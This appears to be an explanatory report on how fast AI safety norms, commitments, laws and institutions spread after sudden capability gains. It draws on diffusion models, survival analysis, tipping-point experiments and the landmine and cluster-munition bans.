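# How Fast AI Safety Norms, Laws and Institutions Spread After Sudden Capability Gains

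## What spreads, and how its speed is measured

Now and then, a new AI model can do things its predecessors could not, and the difference is large and sudden enough for people outside the field to notice. We call this a capability shift. In response, companies may test their models for dangerous abilities before release, legislatures may pass laws, and governments may found bodies to inspect what the companies build. We measure the speed of this response by how many months or years pass after the shift before safety practices, laws and oversight bodies exist, before most of the companies and countries that could adopt them have done so, and before they take effect.

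Different ways of measuring speed can give answers that are years apart. A country can pass a law within months and then take years to apply it, or one pioneer can act at once while everyone else does nothing. A claim such as "regulation lags AI by three years" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was supposed to spread and which events mark the start and end of the delay. Most of the tools for measuring this come from political scientists who studied how policies spread between American states and from medical statisticians who studied how long patients live.

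### Norms, commitments, rules and institutions

Four things can spread after a capability shift: norms, voluntary commitments, binding rules and institutions. A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave, whether or not a law requires it. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, the staff expect a cook with a stomach bug to stay at home, and they think badly of one who turns up. If the restaurant's owners announce that they will list allergens on every menu, they are making a voluntary commitment, which they can withdraw. A law that requires every restaurant to list allergens or pay a fine is a binding rule. An institution is an organisation with staff, a budget and a mandate, such as the inspectorate that visits the kitchen.

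In AI, many people expect developers to test powerful models before release, and that expectation is a norm. A frontier safety policy, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, is a voluntary commitment unless a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act contains binding rules. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, is an institution. These spread at different speeds for practical reasons. A company can publish a commitment quickly, but a law needs a draft, a majority and usually a transition period, and an institution has to hire staff.

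Norms are the hardest to date because nobody signs them into force. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they look for evidence of it in how people justify themselves. For example, the American government explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. Because the United States recognised the norm but kept using the mines, Finnemore and Sikkink measure the existence of a norm separately from changes in behaviour. A researcher who dates an AI safety norm by the first company that feels obliged to excuse its non-compliance may therefore get an earlier date than one who looks for the first company that complies.

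They also warn against treating several norms as a single norm. Pre-release testing may spread while accident reporting does not, and a study that measured "AI safety norms" as a whole would miss the difference.

Adoption is one company's, state's or country's decision to take up a norm, rule or institution. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population in which earlier adoptions affect later ones. *Of Dominoes and Firewalls* (Solingen, 2012) uses a similar definition from David Strang, in which earlier adoption changes the probability that the remaining non-adopters will follow. If a new model alarmed ten governments in the same week and each wrote a law independently, adoptions would rise as fast as if the governments had copied each other. Solingen notes that scholars disagree on whether such parallel reactions to a common source count as diffusion; under the definition used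 here, they do not. The distinction matters for efforts to speed up adoption, because winning over one state can bring others along only if states influence each other.

### When the clock starts

A capability shift means that AI systems can do more, whereas an incident means that something has gone wrong. The OECD's guide to terms, *Name it to tame it*, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for cases where harm is possible but has not happened.

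A shift and an incident can each occur without the other. A model that suddenly becomes good at finding software flaws may be a hazard immediately but cause no harm for years. An old, unremarkable model can cause an incident if a hospital uses it for a task it is unsuited to. Either event may become a warning shot, meaning that it draws the attention of policymakers and the public to an extreme future risk without itself being a global catastrophe.

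The choice of starting event can greatly change the measured speed. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model in January 2030 that can write working attack code. In September 2031 criminals use it to shut down a hospital network, and in March 2032 a parliament passes a law against releasing such models without safeguards. The law came 26 months after the capability shift and six months after the incident. Both figures are correct, but the first is useful for judging whether governments can act before anyone is hurt, and the second for judging how quickly they act afterwards.

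Shifts are also harder to date than most incidents. The developer may have had the capability in its laboratory for months before release, and the public may notice it only weeks after. If a bill is already before parliament when the shift comes and becomes law five months later, its passage may be due entirely, partly or not at all to the new model. Researchers may also be tempted to pick the shifts that people remember, which tend to be the ones that led to something. Solingen argues that students of diffusion should study what fails to spread as closely as what spreads. For AI, that means including the shifts after which no government acted. Leaving them out would make every estimate of response time too short.

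### When the clock stops

The time a law takes can be measured to at least five endpoints: when someone proposes it, when the legislature enacts it, when it enters into force, when an authority first enforces it, and when companies change what they do. Entry into force makes it part of the law, though its particular duties may apply only later. Companies may change last or, if they prepare early, well before any enforcement.

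The possible end points for measuring a law's spread can be years apart, as the EU's AI Act shows. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), its first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and its duties for providers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission could fine those providers only from August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, called this the end of a grace period. Under an amendment of July 2026, duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028. A measurement made before the amendment, using the original date of August 2026 for recruitment systems, would have been sixteen months too short.

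"First enforcement" also needs a definition, since it could mean a letter, an inspection, an order or a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. That could count as first enforcement if the definition includes letters, but not if it requires a fine. Voluntary commitments have no enforcement date in this sense. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the first time a company accepts a disadvantage to keep its promise, such as a delayed release.

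Adoption can also be reversed, as when a law is repealed or a promise is withdrawn, and the speed of adoption doesn't show how long a rule lasted. Cancer researchers measure the time to death separately from the time between a response to treatment and a relapse, which is the equivalent of a repeal or withdrawal. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) insist that a study state which event it means and when observation starts and ends.

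### Ten states and one rule

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose ten states could adopt the same safety rule after a capability shift. Eight adopt it 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 9 years after the shift, and two never do.

| Year after the shift | States without the rule at the start of the year | States that adopt | Hazard rate | Total adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 3 |
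| 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 8 |

First-response time is the time from the triggering event to the first adoption, which is one year here. Half-adoption time is the time from the same event until half of the possible adopters have adopted. Here that is three years, because the fifth of the ten states acts in year 3.

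The hazard rate is the chance that an actor which has not yet adopted does so in the next period. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) brought this measure into the study of American state policy. The paper records one observation per state per year until the state adopts, and calls the states still without the policy the risk set. The risk set shrinks as states adopt, so a single adoption in year 9 produces the highest hazard rate in the table because only three states remained. With so few states, the yearly rates vary widely, so it helps to pool them. The ten states spend 48 state-years in the risk set over the nine years and produce eight adoptions, a rate of one in six per year.

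Berry and Berry start their clock when the first state adopts a policy, because it is hard to establish when any state first seriously considered it. For lotteries, the clock starts with New Hampshire in 1964. This works well for explaining which state adopts next, but it leaves out the time before the first adoption. Measured this way, the ten invented states reach half-adoption after two years, which excludes the initial year when no state adopted.

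The eight adoption times add up to 30 years, so their mean is 3.75 years. This leaves out the two slowest states, which had not adopted when observation ended after nine years. Statisticians call such cases censored because the event had not happened by the end of observation, so only a minimum waiting time is known. Counting at least nine years for each of these two states puts the mean for all ten above 4.8 years. If both adopted in year 20, the mean would be 7 years.

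The mean among adopters also depends on when the researcher stops looking. After four years it would have been 2.5 years. The half-adoption time is three years in each case, and an observer who stopped after two years could still say correctly that it was longer than two. Median survival in medicine works the same way. Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha (2020), in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)*, describe it as the interval in which the event occurs in half of the participants. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an illustration, 54 of the 78 patients on a combined treatment relapsed. The researchers could give a median time to relapse of 402 days for the whole group without knowing when or whether the other 24 would relapse.

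Censoring affects recent events most, and nearly all the events in AI are recent. An average taken at the end of 2026 of response times to a shift that spring will be less than a year, because slower responses could not have happened yet.

One weakness of half-adoption time is that it depends on who counts as a possible adopter. If eight of ten states adopt a law, the group has passed half, but counting ten more states that show no interest would leave it at eight of twenty. Another weakness is that actors can drop out before they decide, as when a rival buys an AI company that has no safety policy. The standard methods allow for this only if the censoring is what Clark and colleagues call "noninformative", meaning that those who drop out were as likely to adopt later as those who stay. A company that failed because it was careless about everything was probably less likely to adopt a safety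 policy later than the companies that survived.

### Number and adequacy

All of these measures count adoptions equally, whether or not anyone enforces them. Suppose that only three of the eight states, those that acted in years 3, 6 and 9, paid for inspectors, a difference that would not appear in the statute books. If the end point is a rule with somebody to enforce it, the first response took three years instead of one, and the ten states never reached half-adoption.

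The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) notes that a government policy for improving regulation can be "on the books" with few resources behind it. Researchers therefore need separate data on inputs such as the budget, outputs (what the policy produces) and outcomes. For an AI rule, the inputs might be the number of inspectors, the outputs the number of models they examined, and the outcome whether the models did less harm.

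There is no agreed measure of whether AI rules are adequate. The best-known indices of AI governance count laws, strategies and published frameworks, which are much easier to count than outcomes. If a rule exists to prevent a rare catastrophe, a decade without one could mean either that the rule worked or that the danger was small. Governments also disagree about what a good result would be, since some put individual rights first and others industrial growth or state control. Most of the rules are only a few years old. Banking supervisors had a similar problem defining a safe bank and settled on ratios of capital to risky assets, which an auditor can check, but AI has no accepted equivalent.

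A bad rule can also spread quickly. A legislature that acts within months may write its law around the most discussed model of the moment, and the law may fit the next model badly. Companies may copy each other's safety policies quickly because the policies require little of them. Slowness can also do harm, since people may be hurt while a careful government drafts its law. Norms raise a further difficulty because, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe, by definition no norm is bad in the eyes of those who promote it. They give racial superiority and imperialism as examples of once-powerful norms, and a half-adoption time could be calculated for those too.

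## Mathematical models of spread and laboratory tests of them

Eight of the ten invented states adopted over nine years, but the table does not show why one state acted in year 1 and another in year 9. Mathematical models of spread offer possible explanations. Each model assumes that something in particular leads an actor to adopt, such as news from outside or the example of others, and is used to calculate how fast adoption would then grow. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on small groups of people playing games for money.

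### Outside influence and imitation

Frank Bass published the best-known model of spread in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer durables. In his model, some people buy because of an outside influence, such as an advertisement, and others because existing owners influence them. With AI rules, a capability shift is an outside influence on a government, and other governments' laws are examples it may copy.

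Let F be the share of possible adopters that have adopted so far. Let p stand for outside influence and q for imitation. The Bass model is then a single equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is how fast the share of adopters grows. On the right, 1 − F is the share that has not yet adopted, and p + qF is the hazard rate for those actors. At the start F is zero, so only outside influence drives adoption. As adopters accumulate, the imitation term qF grows and adoption can speed up. It slows near the end because few actors are left to adopt. If imitation is strong enough, F follows an S-shaped curve over time.

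Collecting everything that contains F on one side and integrating from F = 0 gives

ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

where ln is the natural logarithm and t is the time since the triggering event. When F is one half, the fraction in square brackets equals 2 + q/p, so the half-adoption time is

ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

With illustrative values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year, which do not come from data on AI rules, half-adoption takes 6.3 years. A shock that raised p to 0.15 would cut this to 2.8 years, while doubling only q to 0.8 would cut it to 4.0 years.

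| Case | p | q | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.03 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| Stronger outside influence | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Stronger imitation | 0.03 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

Extra outside influence speeds up adoption mostly in the early stages. It brings the first 10% of adoptions forward by about a year and a half, compared with half a year for extra imitation, but the two cases reach 90% adoption at almost the same time. A quick first response is therefore little help in predicting how soon the last adopters will act.

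The second row assumes that the shock is permanent, but attention to a new AI model usually fades. If p rises to 0.15 for one year and then drops back to 0.03, a sixth of the actors adopt during that year, and half have adopted after 4.2 years. In this example, even a brief shock brings half-adoption forward by about two years, and the actors that adopted during it continue to serve as examples to others.

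This version of the model assumes that everyone eventually adopts, which is optimistic for laws. If only 60% of states ever adopted, five-sixths of them would have to do so before half of all states had the law. With the starting values, that would take 10 years instead of 6.3.

### A crowd of one hundred

The Bass model also gives every actor that has not yet adopted the same chance of adopting at any given moment. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled people as having different thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

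A crowd of 100 people in a square might riot, and each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the window still gets broken, but the riot ends there because nobody is willing to join a lone rioter.

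The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by one hundredth of a person. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a disturbed troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

To check whether the result depended on such a neat row of thresholds, Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. As he spread the thresholds more widely, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, passed roughly 12.2. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose residents' thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99. Of these crowds, 37% contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain one starter but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about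 half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same population.

If governments behave like this, an AI law could stop at a single country even though nearly all the others would have adopted it if a second country had. Its failure to spread would not show that they opposed it. Average support would also be a poor guide to whether the law spreads, because the outcome can depend on whether one particular government's threshold is 1 or 2. A capability shift that changes that government's mind may matter more than one that slightly worries every government.

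A person's decision to join also depends on who has already joined. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people are rioting. If he weighed everyone equally, he would stay out. But 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of them are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. He therefore sees 63 out of 120 rioting, and joins. A country that trades mainly with the European Union may likewise give extra weight to EU law.

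These cascades are fragile partly because the models assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict rule with a probability of acting that rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes a person's threshold. They also let people drop out after joining. In one of their settings, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. Adding a little randomness of this kind removed most of the unpredictability. When participation falls short of the next person's threshold, somebody is likely to act early anyway and keep the cascade going.

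This makes a safety rule less likely to stop at the first government that adopts it, as Granovetter's riot stopped at one rioter. Governments sometimes act unpredictably, and one with an unusually keen minister may become the missing second adopter. However, Macy and Evtushenko found that chance behaviour has a larger effect in larger groups, so a missing adopter might hold up spread for longer among half a dozen leading AI companies than among 190 governments.

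### Hidden opinions

Thresholds are hard to observe, and people may hide them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term "preference falsification" for saying in public something other than what one would vote for in a secret ballot. In his model, supporting a side brings rewards that grow with the number of its supporters, while misrepresenting one's view causes psychological discomfort. People who dislike a government therefore keep quiet while the opposition looks small. Those who feel most strongly speak first and, if there are enough of them, make it safer for others to speak.

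In one of Kuran's numerical examples, the government has everyone's public support. The opposition can win only if people come to expect that more than 50% are on its side. The opposition then becomes better at rewarding its followers, perhaps with foreign money, and that threshold falls to 20%. Public support for the government is still 100%, so nobody could tell from what people say that the government has become much easier to overthrow.

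Kuran had the Iranian revolution in mind. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed, and as late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Afterwards, there were many explanations, and once people felt free to air their grievances, the revolution looked as if it had been coming for years.

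The same could happen with AI rules. Suppose most executives in an industry privately want compulsory testing but oppose it in public because their investors do. An accident that made support respectable could lead many of them to back testing openly within weeks, and commentators would then find signs of the change in earlier events. A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, which *Modelling social norms* defines as believing that one's own view is in the minority when it is widely shared. An anonymous survey might reveal either the hidden support or the mistaken belief.

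Kuran's theory is hard to test after the event, because one can attribute almost any surprise to opinions that nobody recorded. A fair test needs a record of private views from before the change. Even that record would not predict when the change would happen, because in the model growing private discontent can make a revolution possible but cannot start one by itself. A secret ballot in which 80% of legislators favoured an AI law would show that rapid change was possible, but the change might still be ten years away.

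### The yearly chance of adopting

To work with records of actual laws, researchers commonly use a discrete-time hazard model. It starts from yearly records like those Berry and Berry used for lotteries. The researcher adds columns for whatever might matter, such as whether a shock occurred that year, how many neighbours already had the law and who controlled the legislature. A statistical program then estimates how strongly each is associated with adoption. A common form is

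ln[h / (1 − h)] = a + b₁(shock) + b₂(neighbours) + b₃(hostile legislature)

Here h is the hazard rate for a given state in a given year, and h / (1 − h) is the same chance written as odds. The logarithm keeps h between 0 and 100% whatever values the factors take, and it means that each factor multiplies the odds.

In an invented example, a state with no shock, no adopting neighbours and a friendly legislature has a 5% chance of adopting in a given year, or odds of 1 to 19. A shock triples the odds, each adopting neighbour multiplies them by 1.5, and a hostile legislature halves them. A shock alone raises the yearly chance to 14%. A shock and two adopting neighbours raise it to 26%, or to 15% if the legislature is hostile.

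At a steady adoption rate of 5% a year, half of a large group of such states would have adopted a law within 14 years. At a steady 26%, half would have adopted one by the end of the third year. But if the shock triples the odds of adoption for only one year and nothing else changes, 86% of the states will still have no law when that year ends.

The Bass model also includes both effects, with a shock raising p and imitation entering through q. The hazard model allows for differences between states and can separate a neighbour's influence from a distant country's. But it requires data from many state-years in which some states experienced the shock or had adopting neighbours and others did not.

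### Overturning a convention

Real legislatures rarely provide such clean comparisons, which is one reason to run laboratory experiments. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many determined people it takes to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them at random into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random, and both typed a name for the same picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players did not know how large their group was and saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group quickly settled on one name.

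The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, a majority adopted the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the new name succeeded only in the group with one more confederate.

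The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, a sharp division for ten small groups. This result also agrees with the model that Centola and colleagues used, in which people choose the name that has worked best in the encounters they remember. The model's threshold rises with the number of encounters people remember, and players in the experiment behaved as if they remembered about twelve. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be universal.

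A committed minority above the threshold still needs time to overturn a convention. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reports simulations in which larger committed minorities succeeded faster, and even a sufficiently large minority failed when the simulation was too short. Similarly, an observer who looks at an AI norm two years after a capability shift could conclude that it has failed when it is still spreading slowly.

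### Staying with a norm that nobody wants

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups that would benefit from change but might fail to make it. They published a version of this working paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. They recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, and formed 54 groups, most with 20 members.

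In every round, each player met a random partner and chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Over time, one player after another began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by changing. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, and each player's penalty increased with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first players to switch lost the most.

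The tipping threshold in this game is the share of players who must have switched before an ordinary player gains by following. It equals one half minus half the ratio of the benefit of switching to the maximum penalty. The threshold is therefore 43% if the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of the penalty. The model implied that groups would nearly always change if the threshold was below about 35%, and that the chance of change would drop sharply towards zero as the threshold rose above that level.

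| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
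| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. In the fourth, which had the most discouraging result, players could have made change cheaper by lowering the penalty, but they raised it instead, especially after losing money to a mismatch. They seem to have been protecting themselves from the cost of the transition, and most of their groups stayed with blue.

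A poll worked nearly as well as altering the payoffs. It was free to join and showed players that others also wanted green. By contrast, instant feedback on what others were doing mostly discouraged pioneers, because they quickly saw that nearly everyone was still choosing blue. If governments are in a similar position, a joint statement of what they would support could encourage action more than a running count of how few have acted. Even where the change succeeded, most pioneers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. The same seems true of a company that delays a model for safety testing while its rivals do not.

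Two other experiments bear on how fast norms change and how long they last. Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015), in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, found that a delay between supporting a change and seeing it happen made groups less likely to abandon a norm they disliked. Talking to each other did not necessarily help when the future was uncertain. Legislation also involves long delays between support and change. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 30-day game in which players faced a possible shared loss. Higher risk produced stronger norms of cooperation, which eroded less easily when the risk changed. A capability shift that frightens people might therefore create norms that outlast the fear, although thirty days is a short time by the standards of public policy.

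### Does the 25% figure hold up?

Researchers have followed up on the tipping point mostly through reanalysis and simulation, and much less often by repeating the experiment with new people. Andreoni and colleagues applied their own threshold model to the ten groups in the naming game and correctly predicted the outcome in all of them. This result supports the general mechanism, but it relies on the same 194 people as the original experiment.

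*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) applied the naming game to groups of AI language models. In its simulations, committed minorities again overturned a convention once they were large enough, but they had to be larger to displace a name the models were already inclined to choose. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were so biased that they abandoned the less favored name without any committed minority. AI rules also differ from interchangeable names because some cost companies far more than others.

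Estimates of the critical mass range from 3.5% to 40% across earlier studies, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) offers one explanation for this wide range. In its model, people interact in groups as well as pairs, and a very small minority can be enough if individuals have only a limited tendency to change their views. A more recent summary in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical figure at 20% to 30%, but notes that it is sensitive to how people are connected and what they remember.

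Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) conclude from the two main experiments that 25% to 35% of a population can establish a new norm, but the two ends of this range measure different things. In the naming game, 25% is the share of players who are confederates and will never give in. In the colour game, ordinary players rarely started the change when the tipping threshold was above 35%. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest from historical cases that norms among states tip at around one-third, which may be close to these figures only by coincidence.

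### From the laboratory to legislatures

Early adoptions can fit many different curves. If 50 countries could adopt an AI rule, and about two have done so after one year and four after two, the Bass model with the starting values used above fits this pattern and implies that half the countries will adopt within 6.3 years. A model with no imitation and a constant hazard rate of 4.5% a year also fits, but it implies that reaching half will take about 15 years. So does a model in which only 12 countries are ever interested and each adopts at a rate of 20% a year, so adoption never reaches half. The expected totals under the three models are 8, 6 and 5 after three years, close enough that chance could easily hide the differences, and 17, 10 and 8 after five years. Most AI rules are too recent to show which curve they follow.

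A common shock can also look like imitation. Governments that react independently to the same new AI model will finish their laws at different times, and fitting the Bass model to those dates could produce a positive q, the imitation coefficient, even if no government copied another. A hazard model can account for shocks that affect all governments at once by giving each year its own baseline. But the effect of the shock itself then can't be estimated, because every government experienced it in the same year. Better evidence of imitation would come from comparing governments that were equally exposed to the new AI model but had different ties to the early adopters, or from finding passages copied from one law into another.

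The participants in these experiments also differ from the people and institutions that shape AI policy. Students in a coordination game know the payoffs, face a simple choice and can reverse it in the next round. A legislature needs a majority in favour on the same day, committees can block a bill that most members want, and lobbyists may spend years trying to weaken it. Players in the naming game all had the same influence, whereas a few governments and companies control most of the development of advanced AI. Kuran's model allows for unequal influence, so a small but powerful part of the population can bring about a revolution, but the two main experiments did not test this.

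Finally, laboratory time does not convert into calendar time. Andreoni and colleagues ran sessions of less than 75 minutes, and one round could correspond to a week of corporate decisions or to a whole parliamentary term. The experiments give reasons to expect long periods of stability followed by sudden change, but they can't show whether the change would take months or decades.

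## Political theories of sudden institutional change

Political scientists have described similar patterns of stability and sudden change among states, whose laws and treaties have calendar dates. Their theories differ on what ends a period of stability, and therefore on how soon to expect new rules after a capability shift.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, a few people with strong views about how states ought to behave, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to win governments over. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs usually act out of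 empathy or conviction, and they need an organisation to work through, either their own or an existing one such as the United Nations.

In the cascade stage, governments that have adopted the norm pressure the rest through praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. A government with no strong view may adopt the norm because it wants to look legitimate, fit in with its peers or gain their esteem. By the internalization stage, hardly anyone argues about the norm. Soldiers, lawyers and civil servants learn it in training and follow it out of habit.

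Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach the cascade, counting from the start of the American campaign at Seneca Falls in 1848. By 1930, twenty countries had adopted it. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, about ten times the earlier rate. No country adopted it before 1930 without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some later did so without such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third figure comes partly from those twenty states, which were about a third of all states at the time. They tentatively offer it as the usual minimum, and add that some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For a rule on training the most powerful AI models, these critical states would be the few where companies train them. If a hundred other governments adopted the rule without those few, the risk could stay almost unchanged. A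 rule on AI in hospitals would not depend on a few critical states, because every country has hospitals.

A norm's content also affects whether it spreads. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people tend to spread widely, especially when the harm follows directly from its cause. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached a tipping point. On this view, an AI model that helped someone poison a water supply would lead to a norm sooner than one that gradually made banks more fragile.

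Finnemore and Sikkink also suspect that norms now spread faster. The norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years. But they compare only two cases and acknowledge that the evidence is too thin for a firm conclusion.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The campaigns against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions allow a better test, because researchers counted supporters while the campaigns were under way. The counts below come from *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019), and the percentages assume 193 states.

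| Ban | Date | States in support | Share | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | August 1994 | 4 | 2% | Statement or national policy |
| | April 1996 | 29 | 15% | Statement or national policy |
| | October 1996 | 50 | 26% | Attending the first conference |
| | June 1997 | 97 | 50% | Endorsing a declaration |
| | December 1997 | 122 | 63% | Signing the treaty |
| Cluster munitions | September 2006 | 8 | 4% | National policy or joint proposal |
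| | November 2006 | 30 | 16% | Joint declarations |
| | February 2007 | 46 | 24% | Endorsing a declaration |
| | May 2007 | 65 | 34% | Endorsing a declaration |
| | December 2008 | 94 | 49% | Signing the treaty |

Finnemore and Sikkink place the landmine tipping point in May 1997, when 60 states supported a ban. Petrova places the tipping points for both landmines and cluster munitions earlier, at roughly 30 states, when Canada and then Norway moved to negotiate outside the existing arms talks. The cluster-munition figures support her view. Support grew by 35 states in the six months before it passed a third of states, and by only 29 in the nineteen months after. The landmine figures are less clear, since support sped up after April 1996 and again after May 1997. Both series also mix forms of support that demand little of a government with forms that demand more. Sending a diplomat to a conference,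 for example, does not require a government to give up any weapons.

The United States, Russia and China opposed both bans. Petrova argues that this opposition helped the bans gain support. In her account, early supporters wanted to be seen as leaders, and campaigners rewarded them by "naming and praising" rather than shaming those that held back. Great powers that stayed out presumably left more of the credit to smaller countries. For AI, this would make a treaty among middle-sized states easier to start than the one-third rule implies, but it would not help bring in the critical states.

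The landmine treaty was negotiated quickly, in 14 months, according to the newsletter theoptionspace. That period runs from the Ottawa conference in October 1996 to the signing ceremony in December 1997. Counting from August 1994, when a ban had four supporters, gives 40 months, and the treaty came into force only in 1999. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" it in December 1997, but states only signed it that month, and Petrova counts 122 signatures.

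It is doubtful that states ever internalized the ban. Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* found widespread changes in behaviour among members and outsiders, including the United States. Yet the United States supplied antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing regional security. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so all five had left within eight months of the first announcement. Ukraine is still a member but has declared the treaty suspended and has been making and laying mines.

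These were the first withdrawals since the treaty came into force, and Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026), and the cluster-munition ban had 124 that September (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Munitions*, 2026). Most adopters have stayed, but those that left did so when the norm became a greater burden, and an AI safety norm that requires a country to give up a military advantage could be just as vulnerable.

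The norm life cycle model predicts that adoption is slow at first, rises sharply once around a third of states have adopted a norm, and then stabilizes. It would be evidence against the model if norms regularly began to spread rapidly at 15%, or stalled after a third of states, including the critical ones, had adopted them. The withdrawals from the mine ban are evidence against it only if the states that withdrew had internalized the ban. Defenders of the model can reply that they never had, which is hard to check without a measure of internalization taken before 2025.

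### Policy windows

Finnemore and Sikkink explain why governments follow each other, while John Kingdon, an American political scientist, asked why a government takes up an issue at all. His 1984 account drew on American health and transport policy. He pictured three streams that flow mostly independently, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. One contains the problems competing for attention, another the proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and the third the politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three.

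Policy entrepreneurs connect solutions to problems, and they often have the solution first. For example, an official may have spent years on a plan to license AI developers. When a new model alarms the public, she presents licensing as the answer, and she would have done the same if the alarm had been about something slightly different. A law passed quickly may therefore be an old proposal that fits the new danger only loosely.

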